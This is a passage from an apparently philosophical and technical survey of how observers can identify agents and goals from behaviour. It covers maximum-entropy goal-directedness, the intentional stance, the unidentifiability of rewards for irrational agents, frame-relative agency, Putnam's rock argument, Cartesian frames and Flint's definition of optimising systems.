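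The result also depends on which goals and devices are listed. A natural way to avoid choosing them by hand is to include every computable rule and give shorter ones more weight, as AIXI does with environments. But the list of devices then includes programs that work out what an agent would do and do it. Describing an agent as a device lengthens the description only by the length of such a program, so the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed a fixed limit. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for the computing time they need. But everything may then start to look like an agent, because the agent description isn't penalised for the computing time that planning takes. To correct for this, they suggest a heavier penalty on long goals, such as counting each goal's length twice. This is reasonable, but the system's behaviour doesn't determine how large the penalty should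 be.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between two readings with a score. The score, called maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better than chance a goal predicts behaviour. It uses an ordinary causal graph so, unlike the test in *Discovering Agents*, it doesn't require the observer to separate variables from mechanisms.

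In their example, a piece of cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability. A mouse notices where it is and goes towards it 80% of the time. To score the mouse for the goal of getting cheese, the observer proceeds as follows:

1. Find every average amount of cheese that some policy could achieve, from always missing it to always getting it.
2. For each amount, take the most random policy that achieves it. Any other policy would build in assumptions that the goal doesn't justify.
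3. Choose whichever of these policies best predicts the mouse, and subtract the score of an observer who guesses at random.

As a formula,

MEG(π) = max over π* of E[ Σ ( log π*(D | what the agent observes) − log(1/|D|) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual policy, π* ranges over the policies from step 2, the sum runs over the system's decisions D, and |D| is the number of options at decision D. For a single decision, the policies from step 2 choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The parameter β stands for competence and is zero for random choice, infinite for perfect choice and negative for a system that does worse than chance.

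If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1, β = ln 2 best predicts the mouse's behaviour, giving it an 80% probability of going towards the cheese. The score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5, or about 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. Scores for separate decisions add up, so a mouse that chooses the cheese ten times out of ten scores 6.9, which means those choices are 1,024 times as likely from a mouse that always goes to the cheese as from one that chooses at random.

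MacDermott and colleagues prove that their measure has three desirable properties. First, multiplying the utility by a nonzero constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change the score. Second, the score lies between zero and the sum of log |D| over all decisions. It is zero for random behaviour and reaches the maximum if the behaviour is the only optimal policy. Third, the score is zero if the system's decisions can't affect the utility.

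If the observer doesn't know the goal, they can take the highest score over a class of utility functions, such as all functions of a chosen target variable. MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in a windy 4-by-10 grid, where the agent must reach the top right corner without falling off a cliff. A perfect policy scored 37.8 for the true goal. When the goal region grew from one square to three, the score fell to 16.8, because more policies do well at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach the goal.

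When one move in ten was random, the true goal scored only 2.4, while the best goal the program could find scored 26.1. This is probably because the most random policies of step 2 make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while a random move is as likely to go over the cliff as anywhere else. If so, an agent with a low score may still have the goal but make an unexpected kind of mistake.

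### Missing cheese and immovable stones

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise several objections to this measure. They imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that has none. Every route is then equally good, so wandering at random can't be distinguished from pursuing cheese. They conclude that the measure counts any agent as goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

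The measure's own propositions don't support that conclusion. If no policy can get any cheese, all policies achieve the same average, and the most random policy is random choice, so the mouse scores zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is the highest possible score in that grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. But zero is also the lowest possible score, and the natural reading is that the grid offers no evidence either way.

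Rajcic and Søgaard are right that MEG can't recognise a hungry mouse in an empty grid. It would also give zero to a mouse that badly wants the cheese but can't tell where it is because its nose is blocked. MEG detects a goal only if the system also has some ability to reach it. MacDermott and colleagues accept part of this when they say that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a method by Everitt and colleagues that would help, which first estimates what a system can do and then measures how much of that ability it uses for the task.

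Their next example is a stone that craves cheese. A stone has only one option at each step, so the upper limit on its score is log 1 = 0. If the observer gives it two options that make no difference, the proposition about influence again gives zero. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that this proposition may handle the stone example, so they replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. They think the answer depends on how one formalises the situation. That is true if the utility depends on the route as well as the end. If it depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the black hole, every policy has the same average utility and the score is zero, even if the graph has an arrow from the mouse's choice to the black hole.

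A more serious difficulty is telling how specific the goal is. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger. If the only yellow things in the grid are pieces of cheese, every policy gets the same amount of cheese as of yellow things, so those two goals have the same score and none of the propositions can be used to distinguish them.

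One of the theorems makes the problem worse. Suppose the mouse's movements affect whether it eats only by determining which square it reaches. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the mouse's score for reaching squares, under the best utility function over squares, must then be at least as high as its score for eating. They see this as an advantage, because an observer who suspects a plan for next week can already find evidence in what it requires tomorrow. But the score can't show that the mouse wants the square only for the sake of the cheese. Similarly, when four squares counted as the goal in the windy grid, a perfect policy scored 18.9 for that goal but 35.4 for the highest-scoring goal the program could find, because the policy always headed for the nearest of the four.

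An observer can test whether the mouse is after cheese or yellow things by putting some yellow soap in the grid. Kenton and colleagues recommend this kind of intervention, and MacDermott and colleagues also suggest that interventions could distinguish true goals from spurious ones. Each experiment rules out some candidate goals, but finer distinctions always remain to be tested, such as whether the mouse wants the cheese today or would be as happy with it tomorrow.

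Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the measure has trouble with agents that respond to each other. If two mice watch each other while deciding, each one's choice depends on the other's, so the causal graph contains a loop, and the measure can't be applied to graphs with loops. Splitting the decisions into short time steps can remove the loop. But each mouse may also be reasoning about the other's reasoning, and the computation needed to work out what they should do grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

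### Attributing beliefs along with goals

A mouse that runs away from cheese may dislike it, or may want it but be mistaken about where it is. The methods so far avoid this problem by taking the agent's view of its environment as given. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, drop that assumption and look for every combination of beliefs and goals that fits a system's behaviour.

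McGregor and colleagues describe the system as a transducer, which produces an output at random from some distribution, takes an input, and then becomes a new transducer with a possibly different distribution. This captures everything the system would do in response to any series of inputs, without describing what is inside it. The observer then imagines an environment that receives the system's actions, sends back sensor values and produces a success or failure signal that the system can't see. McGregor and colleagues call this a teleo-environment. If the system's policy gives the highest possible chance of at least one success, the observer may say that the system behaves as if it believed it were in that environment and wanted that success, whatever its real environment is.

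Every system passes this test for some teleo-environment. For instance, nothing the system does can be a mistake in a world where success is impossible. A stricter test would exclude such trivial cases by requiring the policy to be the only optimal one. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that this requirement excludes exactly the policies that involve chance.

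The proof has two parts. First, a random policy is never the only optimal one. It amounts to drawing one of several deterministic policies by lot, so its chance of success is an average of theirs. If that average is as high as possible, the policies in it must be just as good. Second, every deterministic policy is the only optimal one in some world. Such a world might send the system any sensor values at all. The system has an even chance of success at each step as long as it does exactly what the policy prescribes, but after one departure it can never succeed again. The prescribed policy is then certain to succeed eventually, and any policy that might depart from it is not.

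A stone that never moves is therefore an optimal agent for a world in which any movement would be disastrous. McGregor and colleagues call the theorem a kind of no-go result and a challenge for the approach of Orseau, McGill and Legg, because being optimal for some goal doesn't distinguish agents from other things. I think the challenge is real but limited. The calculation for the triangle measures how well a short list of goals predicts behaviour, rather than whether some goal fits it, and a goal contrived to fit the stone would either be missing from the list or have a tiny weight. The result therefore depends mostly on the list and the weights. McGregor and colleagues admit that their own framework can't determine which attributions are more natural, and they suspect that the answer depends on the limits on what real systems can compute.

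The other main result concerns how the attributed beliefs change. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of success at the first step but can't tell whether it succeeded. At the second step, action A succeeds only if the first step succeeded, and action B succeeds only if it failed. A second success adds nothing, so A leaves the total chance of success at 90% and B raises it to 100%. The best system always chooses B, as if it were certain that it had failed. An observer who infers its beliefs from this choice will attribute to it a belief that is wrong nine times out of ten.

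McGregor and colleagues prove that, in general, if the beliefs an observer attributes to an optimal system fit at one step, the observer can update them by Bayes' rule on what the system sensed and did, and on the assumption that it hasn't succeeded yet, and the updated beliefs will fit at the next step. They call this kind of updating value-laden filtering. The observer can also get ordinary Bayesian updating by choosing a teleo-environment in which success can happen only once.

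Neither is guaranteed for a system with limited memory. In a version of the problem of the absent-minded driver, a man has to go straight on at one junction and turn at the next to get home, but the junctions look alike and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns or always goes straight on, he never gets home. Tossing a fair coin at each junction gets him home a quarter of the time, and no other rule without memory does as well. McGregor and colleagues show that a case like this has no attribution that updates by value-laden filtering.

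### A reward that fits everything

Even an observer who knows the environment and assumes perfect rationality can't deduce a goal from behaviour alone. Suppose a system receives the same reward c at every step, whatever it does, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ < 1. Every policy then has the value c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ), so all policies are optimal and the constant reward fits any behaviour.

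Such a reward predicts nothing, so it scores zero for goal-directedness and would do no better than random guessing on the list of goals for the triangle. But a reward that equals 1 whenever the system does what it in fact does, and 0 otherwise, perfectly predicts any deterministic behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues exclude this second reward by letting the observer choose target variables that leave out the system's own actions.

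The problem gets harder if the system may be irrational. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy π completely has to find a pair for which p(R) = π. Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because there is always a planner that ignores its input and returns π.

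For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the following pairs all fit perfectly:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gets as much reward as possible | 1 for cheese |
| Gets as little reward as possible | −1 for cheese |
| Ignores the reward and goes to the cheese | 0 for everything |
| Takes the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move the mouse actually makes, 0 for others |

When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and show that preferring simpler pairs doesn't help. Running a planner on its reward function produces the policy, so a few extra instructions turn a program for any fitting pair into a program for π. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than π. But the last two pairs in the table need only π and a few extra instructions,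 so their programs are at most a small constant longer than the shortest program for any fitting pair.

The same argument applies to the mouse that hates cheese. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward adds hardly any code, so an observer can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's real preferences from their exact opposites. These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could always design a language in which the right answer is the shortest program. Taking the program's running time into account doesn't help either.

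Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones, so preferring simplicity would mislead an observer. They don't prove this, but one of their arguments is that a reasonable pair must contain exact information about every bias. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for things, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that what people consider rational varies between cultures and even from one day to the next. The claim about complexity is plausible, but the result about opposite preferences doesn't depend on it.

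The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to help the person being observed. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a helper does, some reward function makes it at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. Since every reward function fits the person's behaviour, observation can't rule out that reward function.

Both of the earlier measures partly share this problem. MEG gives 0.69 to a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, the same as to one that always runs towards it. In the thermostat's record of twenty steps, the goal of leaving the air as it is would contribute exactly as much as the goal of reversing it, with an ε close to 1. The triangle avoids this because it has four moves, and usually several of them are wrong, so a goal that it never serves doesn't predict which wrong move it will take.

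### Assumptions that restore an answer

The simplest remedy is to assume a particular planner in advance. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people choose the best action, or that they choose each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value. The second assumption allows for random mistakes but not for systematic ones. Someone who gives in and buys cake every time they pass a bakery will seem to value cake more than health, however much they regret it. Evans and colleagues instead allowed for particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred their strength along with the preferences. This works as long as the observer's model includes the person's real biases.

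Another remedy is to assume only that agents tend to do better than chance. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version of their measure that gives a negative score to a system that does worse than random choice. This version rules out the cheese-hating mouse, but only by assumption.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they specify what counts as acting reasonably and which rewards are likely. They point out that people constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often agree. Behaviour alone can't settle these questions, so people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions, together with enough data, will be sufficient.

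It may also help to look inside the system being observed. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. She has a full house and can lose only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that he probably doesn't have the tens, or she may want to charm him by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he does. In this hand the two goals are opposites. If an observer could see that she bases her decision on an estimate from the cards, and calls when her own chances are good, that would be strong evidence that she wants the money. But the observer would have to know which state of her brain represents the cards, which is another label nobody has supplied.

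Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to learn such signs from examples. They define a policy's goal-directedness as the probability of getting that policy by optimising a randomly chosen reward function, divided by the probability of getting it by choosing a policy at random. They trained classifiers to estimate this in small artificial worlds, where the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state. Similar classifiers could also distinguish language models fine-tuned on feedback about one word fragment in each text from models fine-tuned on feedback about every fragment.

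Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals leave recognisable traces inside a system, because very different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and their classifiers did no better than chance at identifying a network's task from its raw weights. This is only weak evidence, because another classifier might succeed and because Xu and Rivera used the activity of their language models instead of the weights.

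### What the observer already has to know

All these methods start after someone has found the system and identified its outputs:

| Method | What the observer has at the start |
|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | A system with known inputs and outputs, what its actions lead to, and lists of goals and devices |
| MacDermott and colleagues | The decision variables, the target variables, and a way to try other policies in the same environment |
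| McGregor and colleagues | The possible sensor values and actions, and what the system would do after any series of inputs |
| Armstrong and Mindermann | The possible states and actions, how actions change the states, and the complete policy |

In the toy room, an observer could apply the device-and-agent calculation to the air just as well as to the strip, with the boiler as the input and the air's temperature as the output. In twenty steps with the boiler on half the time, the air follows the boiler nine times out of ten. Warm air bends the strip, and a bent strip turns the boiler off, so the air nearly always does what it would do if its goal were to reverse the boiler. If the list of possible goals includes this one as well as "boiler always on" and "boiler always off", the numbers are the same as before, and the calculation gives a 50% probability that the air is an agent.

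## How much depends on the observer's choice of description

Abel and colleagues argue that an observer can't avoid choices like the one between the strip and the air, because nobody can determine whether a system has agency without first choosing a reference frame. They also argue that this choice is arbitrary.

### Four choices

Abel and colleagues divide a definition of agency by Barandiaran and colleagues into four conditions. A system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. A frame is a set of decisions about how to judge each condition.

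Abel and colleagues illustrate the boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Someone feeling their way through a dark room with the stick gets information through its tip, so it works like part of the arm. If they hold it up to the light and look at it, it is an object in their environment. One could object that moving the boundary just selects a different agent, much as measuring a different mountain gives a different height. Abel and colleagues leave open whether the boundary is special in this way, because they think the other three conditions also depend on the frame.

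To examine where an action comes from, Abel and colleagues compare a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. One could describe falling over as something the wall does, but the energy came from the ball and its operator, whereas the flapping seems to come from within the bird. Energy alone can't identify the source of an action, since the bird got its energy from the seeds it ate. Abel and colleagues instead rely on Kenton and colleagues' finding that whether an agent appears in a causal graph can depend on the graph's variables.

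Goals are the most familiar example of something that depends on the observer's description. An observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so. The observer could also say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. To dismiss such goals as meaningless, the observer needs a further principle, such as Dennett's requirement that attributing the goal should be useful.

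The engineer Lotfi Zadeh remarked in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. The strip in the toy room changes position when the air warms up but always follows the same rule, so it adapts if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues' conclusion that agency depends on the frame doesn't quite follow from their premise that each of its conditions does. If a system had a goal only in some frames and adapted only in the others, it would lack agency in every frame. The conclusion does follow if the observer can make the four choices independently, because lenient choices would then give a system agency and a single strict one would take it away. But the choice of boundary constrains the others, since it determines the system's inputs and outputs.

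They describe their argument as purely philosophical. They do not rigorously define a frame or prove their claim formally, though they suspect the materials for both already exist. They also say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

### Relative but not arbitrary

Velocity is relative to a frame too. Observers can choose any frame, but that choice then determines the velocity. If a passenger walks forwards at 1 metre per second in a train going at 30, their velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the seats and 31 relative to the track. Observers can convert one answer into the other by adding or subtracting the train's velocity, and they all agree on when the passenger will reach the conductor.

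Abel and colleagues show at most that a judgement about agency requires a frame. To show that the choice of frame is arbitrary, they would also have to show that no frame is better justified than any other. They ask which principles are defensible, which leaves open the possibility that some frames are better justified.

Nobody has a general rule for converting judgements about agency from one frame to another, as there is for velocity. A few facts do stay the same when the frame changes, such as the average reward of a fixed policy and the odd number of reversals in the toy room's ring. Neither identifies an agent, but an observer could look for other facts that stay the same.

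Some of the disagreements may also be only verbal. Two observers who argue about whether the strip adapts can agree that, in every frame, its position changes but its rule doesn't. One is using "adapt" to mean a change in position, and the other a change in the rule.

### Patterns worth betting on

Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power might be a principle for choosing frames. Dennett (1991) had already worked out a version of this idea in *Real Patterns*. His example is a picture of ten rows of ninety dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to form five black bars. Random errors then change some of the dots.

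A picture of bars might take 900 bits to send dot by dot. If some of the dots are wrong, one could instead send a short description of the bars and a list of the exceptions. With an efficient code, the list takes about 73 bits if 1% of the dots are wrong and about 730 if 25% are. At 50% it takes all 900, so describing the bars saves nothing. According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot copy, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

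Dennett then applies this to agents in the Game of Life. In principle, someone could build a computer out of gliders and other patterns and program it to play chess against itself. He quotes an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about ten trillion cells, which would make a grid about three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. To predict what comes next, an observer who knew only the rule for cells would have to work out the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. One who knew that the pattern was playing chess could instead look for White's best move and predict which stream of gliders would represent it.

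Describing the grid in terms of chess moves gives very good predictions with very little computation, which is a good reason to say that there are actions in a world whose rule refers only to cells. But the observer first needs an interpretation that pairs glider streams with moves, and someone who had no idea that the grid contained a chess player would be unlikely to find that interpretation.

Dennett's test also rules out many frames. He compares the intentional stance with astrology, which gives its followers an elaborate system of patterns, but nobody has ever got rich by betting on them. Saying that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone it is a rock fails similarly, because it predicts nothing that "it stays as it is" doesn't.

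However, more than one frame can pass the test. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who attribute different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Suppose each makes a hundred yes-or-no predictions about what she will do. They agree on 80 and get 76 of those right. They disagree on the other 20, and each gets 10 right. Each is therefore right 86 times and would make money from even bets. If there is no pattern to who is right when they disagree, neither can use the results to improve.

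The disagreements can be serious. Brown might predict that Ella will kill herself and Jones that she won't. Even if Brown is right, Jones can count his own mistake among the errors he allowed for, just as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner. Dennett accepts that examining Ella's brain closely just before the event would support Brown's prediction, but this would mean leaving the intentional stance for a much more detailed and laborious description. He concludes that both patterns can be equally real and that the choice between them is then up to the observer.

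Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature without contradicting each other. Dennett replied that the analogy fails because Brown and Jones predict different things.

Both kinds of choice occur in the search for agents. In the toy room, choosing whether to call the strip or the air the agent is like choosing a temperature scale, since every event keeps the same probability. Attributing a different goal can be like choosing between Brown and Jones, because it may change what the observer expects next. The observer can therefore use the accuracy of predictions to help choose a goal, but not to choose between the strip and the air.

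### Putnam's rock

An observer who may interpret physical states in any way can describe a rock as doing anything. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) sets out the argument and replies to it.

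Putnam's example is a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. He takes any object, such as a rock, and divides the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute intervals. The rock's total physical state is never exactly the same twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. Each interval therefore has its own set of physical states, s₁ to s₇. Putnam then defines:

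- a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇
- b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆

If a stands for A and b stands for B, the rock goes through ABABABA, as the machine should. The same trick works for any other machine of this kind.

An observer could also map the rock's states to actions, by calling its states in odd minutes "chooses left" and its states in even minutes "chooses right", or by pairing them with the moves of a chess game. If such a mapping were enough for the rock to perform those actions, everything would perform every action.

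Chalmers replies that implementing a machine involves more than going through the right sequence once. If the rock is in a state that stands for A, it must reliably move to one that stands for B, even if something slightly disturbs it. Putnam's mapping doesn't guarantee this, because it covers only what happened to the rock in those seven minutes. The machine's rule may also include states that it never reached, such as C, which is always followed by D. The mapping has to pick out physical states for C and D too, and the rock would have to move from the first to the second if it had been in the first.

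These requirements are easier to meet than they seem. Suppose a watch has a ring around its face that stays wherever someone sets it. When the ring is at 1, an observer calls the odd minutes A and the even minutes B. When it is at 2, the observer calls them C and D. Even if the ring stays at 1 throughout, the watch would have gone from C to D if someone had set the ring to 2. Chalmers proves that anything containing a reliable clock and a dial like this implements every machine that takes no inputs. He thinks most physical systems probably contain both, since even the marks on a rock can serve as a dial.

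He therefore concludes that machines without inputs are too simple to be of interest. A beetle that goes towards the light responds differently to light on the left and on the right, while the watch does the same thing in either case, and relabelling its states will not change that. This is the most useful part of the reply for an observer looking for actions, because it means that a claim about what something chose is also a claim about what it would have done if its input had been different.

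Even then, a program that does no arithmetic can count as testing whether numbers are prime. A prime tester that prints 0 whatever the answer is behaves the same way as a program that always prints 0 without doing any arithmetic. If the second program also has a dial and keeps a list of all its inputs, an observer can pair each possible list with the state the prime tester would be in, and every transition will be correct. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but sees no way to avoid it for machines whose states have no parts.

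Chalmers's solution is to require the states to have parts. Each part of the abstract machine must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and each region must change in the right way for every combination of the other regions' states. A system can still meet this requirement without really implementing the machine if every part keeps a complete record of all the parts. But with three parts, the records triple in length at each step, so after a hundred steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long, which no real system could manage. Chalmers would like to exclude such systems even in principle, but leaves open how.

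Another reason to reject Putnam's mapping is that he has to know what the machine is supposed to do before he can interpret the rock. *Caio Petroncini's Shortform* points out that engineers decide which voltages in a processor count as 0 and 1 before anyone runs a program on it, and the same choice works for every program. Putnam's mapping also doesn't include the rock's states at 12:08, so nobody could use it to predict them.

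Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, disputes that transitions that never happened should matter. He argues that over a limited period every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a machine running a particular program, which is a weaker claim than Putnam's. Chalmers can accept this claim, because he denies only that the sequence is enough for the system to be running the program, but an observer with a single recording has only the sequence.

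Chalmers's conditions also allow a system to implement more than one machine. For example, a circuit might output a high voltage only if both of its inputs are high. If high means "yes", the output is "yes" when both inputs are. If low means "yes", the output is "yes" when at least one input is. Both descriptions are correct for all possible inputs. In *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, Shagrir discusses the problem that such cases pose for theories that explain minds by the computations they perform. Chalmers holds that observers may choose among the descriptions that fit a system, but that whether a given description fits is objective.

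### Tables of options

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) provides some mathematics for comparing different divisions of a world into agent and environment. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible states of the environment, and a function that gives the resulting world a · e for each option a and state e. We can write it as a table with the agent's options as rows, the environment's states as columns and the worlds in the cells.

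Rohin Shah, who summarised the theory in the Alignment Newsletter, gives the example of Alice and Bob, who can each press a big red button. There are only two possible worlds, one in which somebody presses the button and one in which nobody does. This is Alice's frame:

| Alice's options | Bob presses | Bob doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| Press | Pressed | Pressed |
| Don't press | Pressed | Not pressed |

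Bob is part of the environment here. In his own frame, he supplies the rows and Alice supplies the columns. An observer could also treat them as a team. The team's table has two rows, "press" and "don't press", but just one column, because nobody else can affect the button.

Alice, Bob and the team are three agents in the same two worlds, but they have different powers. Alice can make sure the button goes down, but she can't make sure it stays up, because Bob might press it. The team can do either. Similarly, a sports team's environment is the pitch and the other team, while the environment of one of its players also includes their teammates.

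Garrabrant and colleagues relate such frames to one another with a pair of functions that they call a morphism. A morphism from Alice's frame to the team's matches each of Alice's options, a, with an option of the team, g(a). It also matches each state of the team's environment, f, with a state of Alice's environment, h(f). Matched pairs must lead to the same world:

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f,

where ⋆ stands for the team's table. In this case, the team's environment has only one state, which one can match with "Bob doesn't press". Alice's two options then have the same results as the team's. There is no morphism in the opposite direction, because the team can guarantee that the button stays up and none of Alice's options can. This does part of the work that a conversion rule does for velocity, although many pairs of frames have no morphism between them.

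The theory also makes it clear how an agent's options depend on the level of detail. Suppose Alice can see what Bob does before she decides. She now has two more options, which are to do the same as Bob or to do the opposite. If the worlds record only whether anybody pressed the button, doing the same as Bob has exactly the same results as never pressing it, and doing the opposite has the same results as always pressing it. Garrabrant and colleagues treat rows with identical entries as the same act, so Alice still has only two. If the worlds also record who pressed the button, she has four:

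| Alice's options | Bob presses | Bob doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| Press | Both press | Only Alice presses |
| Don't press | Only Bob presses | Nobody presses |
| Do the same as Bob | Both press | Nobody presses |
| Do the opposite | Only Bob presses | Only Alice presses |

The level of detail also affects what Alice can observe. In this theory, an agent can observe a fact if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that amounts to "take the first if the fact is true and the second if it isn't". Alice can observe whether Bob presses the button in the table with four rows, but not in the less detailed version, because its worlds don't include what Bob does.

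However, the theory assumes that agents have choices. Whoever writes the table decides which options to list as rows, and the mathematics doesn't test whether the agent could really take them. Shah shows this with a deliberately unnatural example in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, while the ice sheets in its environment may or may not melt. The resulting table is just as valid as Alice's. He warns readers not to expect the theory to find agents inside a neural network, and notes that it doesn't apply directly to deterministic physical laws. A single recording of the toy room fills only one cell of a table, and the observer has to supply the other rows and columns.

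### Programs the world runs

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy tries to leave less to the observer by asking which computations the physical world is running. Roughly, the world runs a computation if changing the computation's result would change the world's physical state. If 9 × 7 were 64, a laptop that calculates it would display 64 instead of 63, but a rock would be the same.

9 × 7 couldn't have been 64. Kosoy handles this with hypotheses that cover the results of computations as well as physical facts, and that allow for uncertainty about both. She then applies an operation she calls the bridge transform to such a hypothesis to work out which results the physical world reflects. This gives a reason to distinguish the two programs that print 0. If 91 were prime, the prime tester would go through different internal states before printing its 0, while the program that does no arithmetic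 would run the same way.

In this theory, which Kosoy calls physicalism, an observer locates an agent by its program instead of its boundary. In Demski and Garrabrant's example of Emmy and her duplicate, the observer doesn't have to decide which robot is Emmy before looking for her, because the world runs her program in both places.

To show that an agent exists, an observer must do more than find its program. Kosoy imagines that the agent can use a separate computer, the "envelope", to do calculations for it. The agent's policy then includes what it asks the envelope to calculate as well as what it does in the world. The observer must at least check that the world contains the calculations the agent appears to make. Kosoy suspects that this condition is too weak, because it doesn't show that those calculations have any causal connection with what the agent observes.

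Two systems could therefore behave identically and still differ as agents because they run different computations. Distinguishing them is an advantage over methods that consider only behaviour, but it requires information that a record of behaviour doesn't contain. The observer needs a hypothesis about how physical events depend on the results of computations, and an account of what it means for the agent to use its envelope. Kosoy suggests that it may be necessary to penalise complicated accounts, much as Orseau and colleagues penalise complicated goals. The observer's choice of description would then depend on the choice of penalty.

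### Optimising systems

An observer can also describe optimisation without deciding where the agent ends. Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system as a physical process in which some part of the world moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations. It must do this from a wide range of starting points, which Flint calls the basin, and despite disturbances along the way. He treats everything involved as a single system and doesn't look for a separate engine or mind that does the optimising.

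Suppose a thermostat brings a room to within half a degree of 20 from any temperature between 5 and 35, even if somebody opens a window for a while. The room and the thermostat together are an optimising system, and the observer doesn't have to decide whether the metal strip in the thermostat or the air is doing the optimising.

Flint's definition excludes most trivial claims that a process was aiming at exactly the outcome it reached, because the process would have to reach that outcome from many other starting points too. *Defining optimization* considers the worry that someone could make such a claim about any process, but doesn't regard it as a serious challenge. Flint's definition does include a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl and returns there when nudged. *Defining optimization* points out that most definitions of optimisation include simple systems like this, although people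 are usually interested in optimisation that is surprising or impressive.

The definition also doesn't identify actions. The observer can find that the marble and bowl together reach a target, or that the room and thermostat do, but must divide each system into parts before asking what either part does.

The observer's description also affects the result. In the toy room, all eight combinations of air, strip and boiler are equally likely in the long run, wherever the room starts, so the room has no small set of targets and isn't an optimising system. A real thermostat can seem to have no target either if the observer records too little detail. The temperature usually drifts slightly above and below 20 degrees, so a record of only "warm" and "cold" will keep switching between the two. A record in tenths of a degree will show the room settling into a narrow range.

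Adding variables to the description can make a system look like a more powerful optimiser than it is. Suppose the observer adds ten switches to the description of the room, and something resets them all to 0 at every step. There are now 1,024 times as many possible starting points, but the set of targets is no bigger. By this measure the room has become a much more powerful optimiser, although it controls the temperature no better than before.

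Even whether a target is small can depend on the description. Ink dropped into a glass of water spreads until the water is the same colour throughout. An observer who records the shade at ten depths will see the glass reach a single configuration from almost any starting point, even if somebody stirs it. An observer who records the position of every molecule will see the glass keep moving among configurations that make up nearly all the possible ones. The ink is therefore an optimising system under the first description but not the second.
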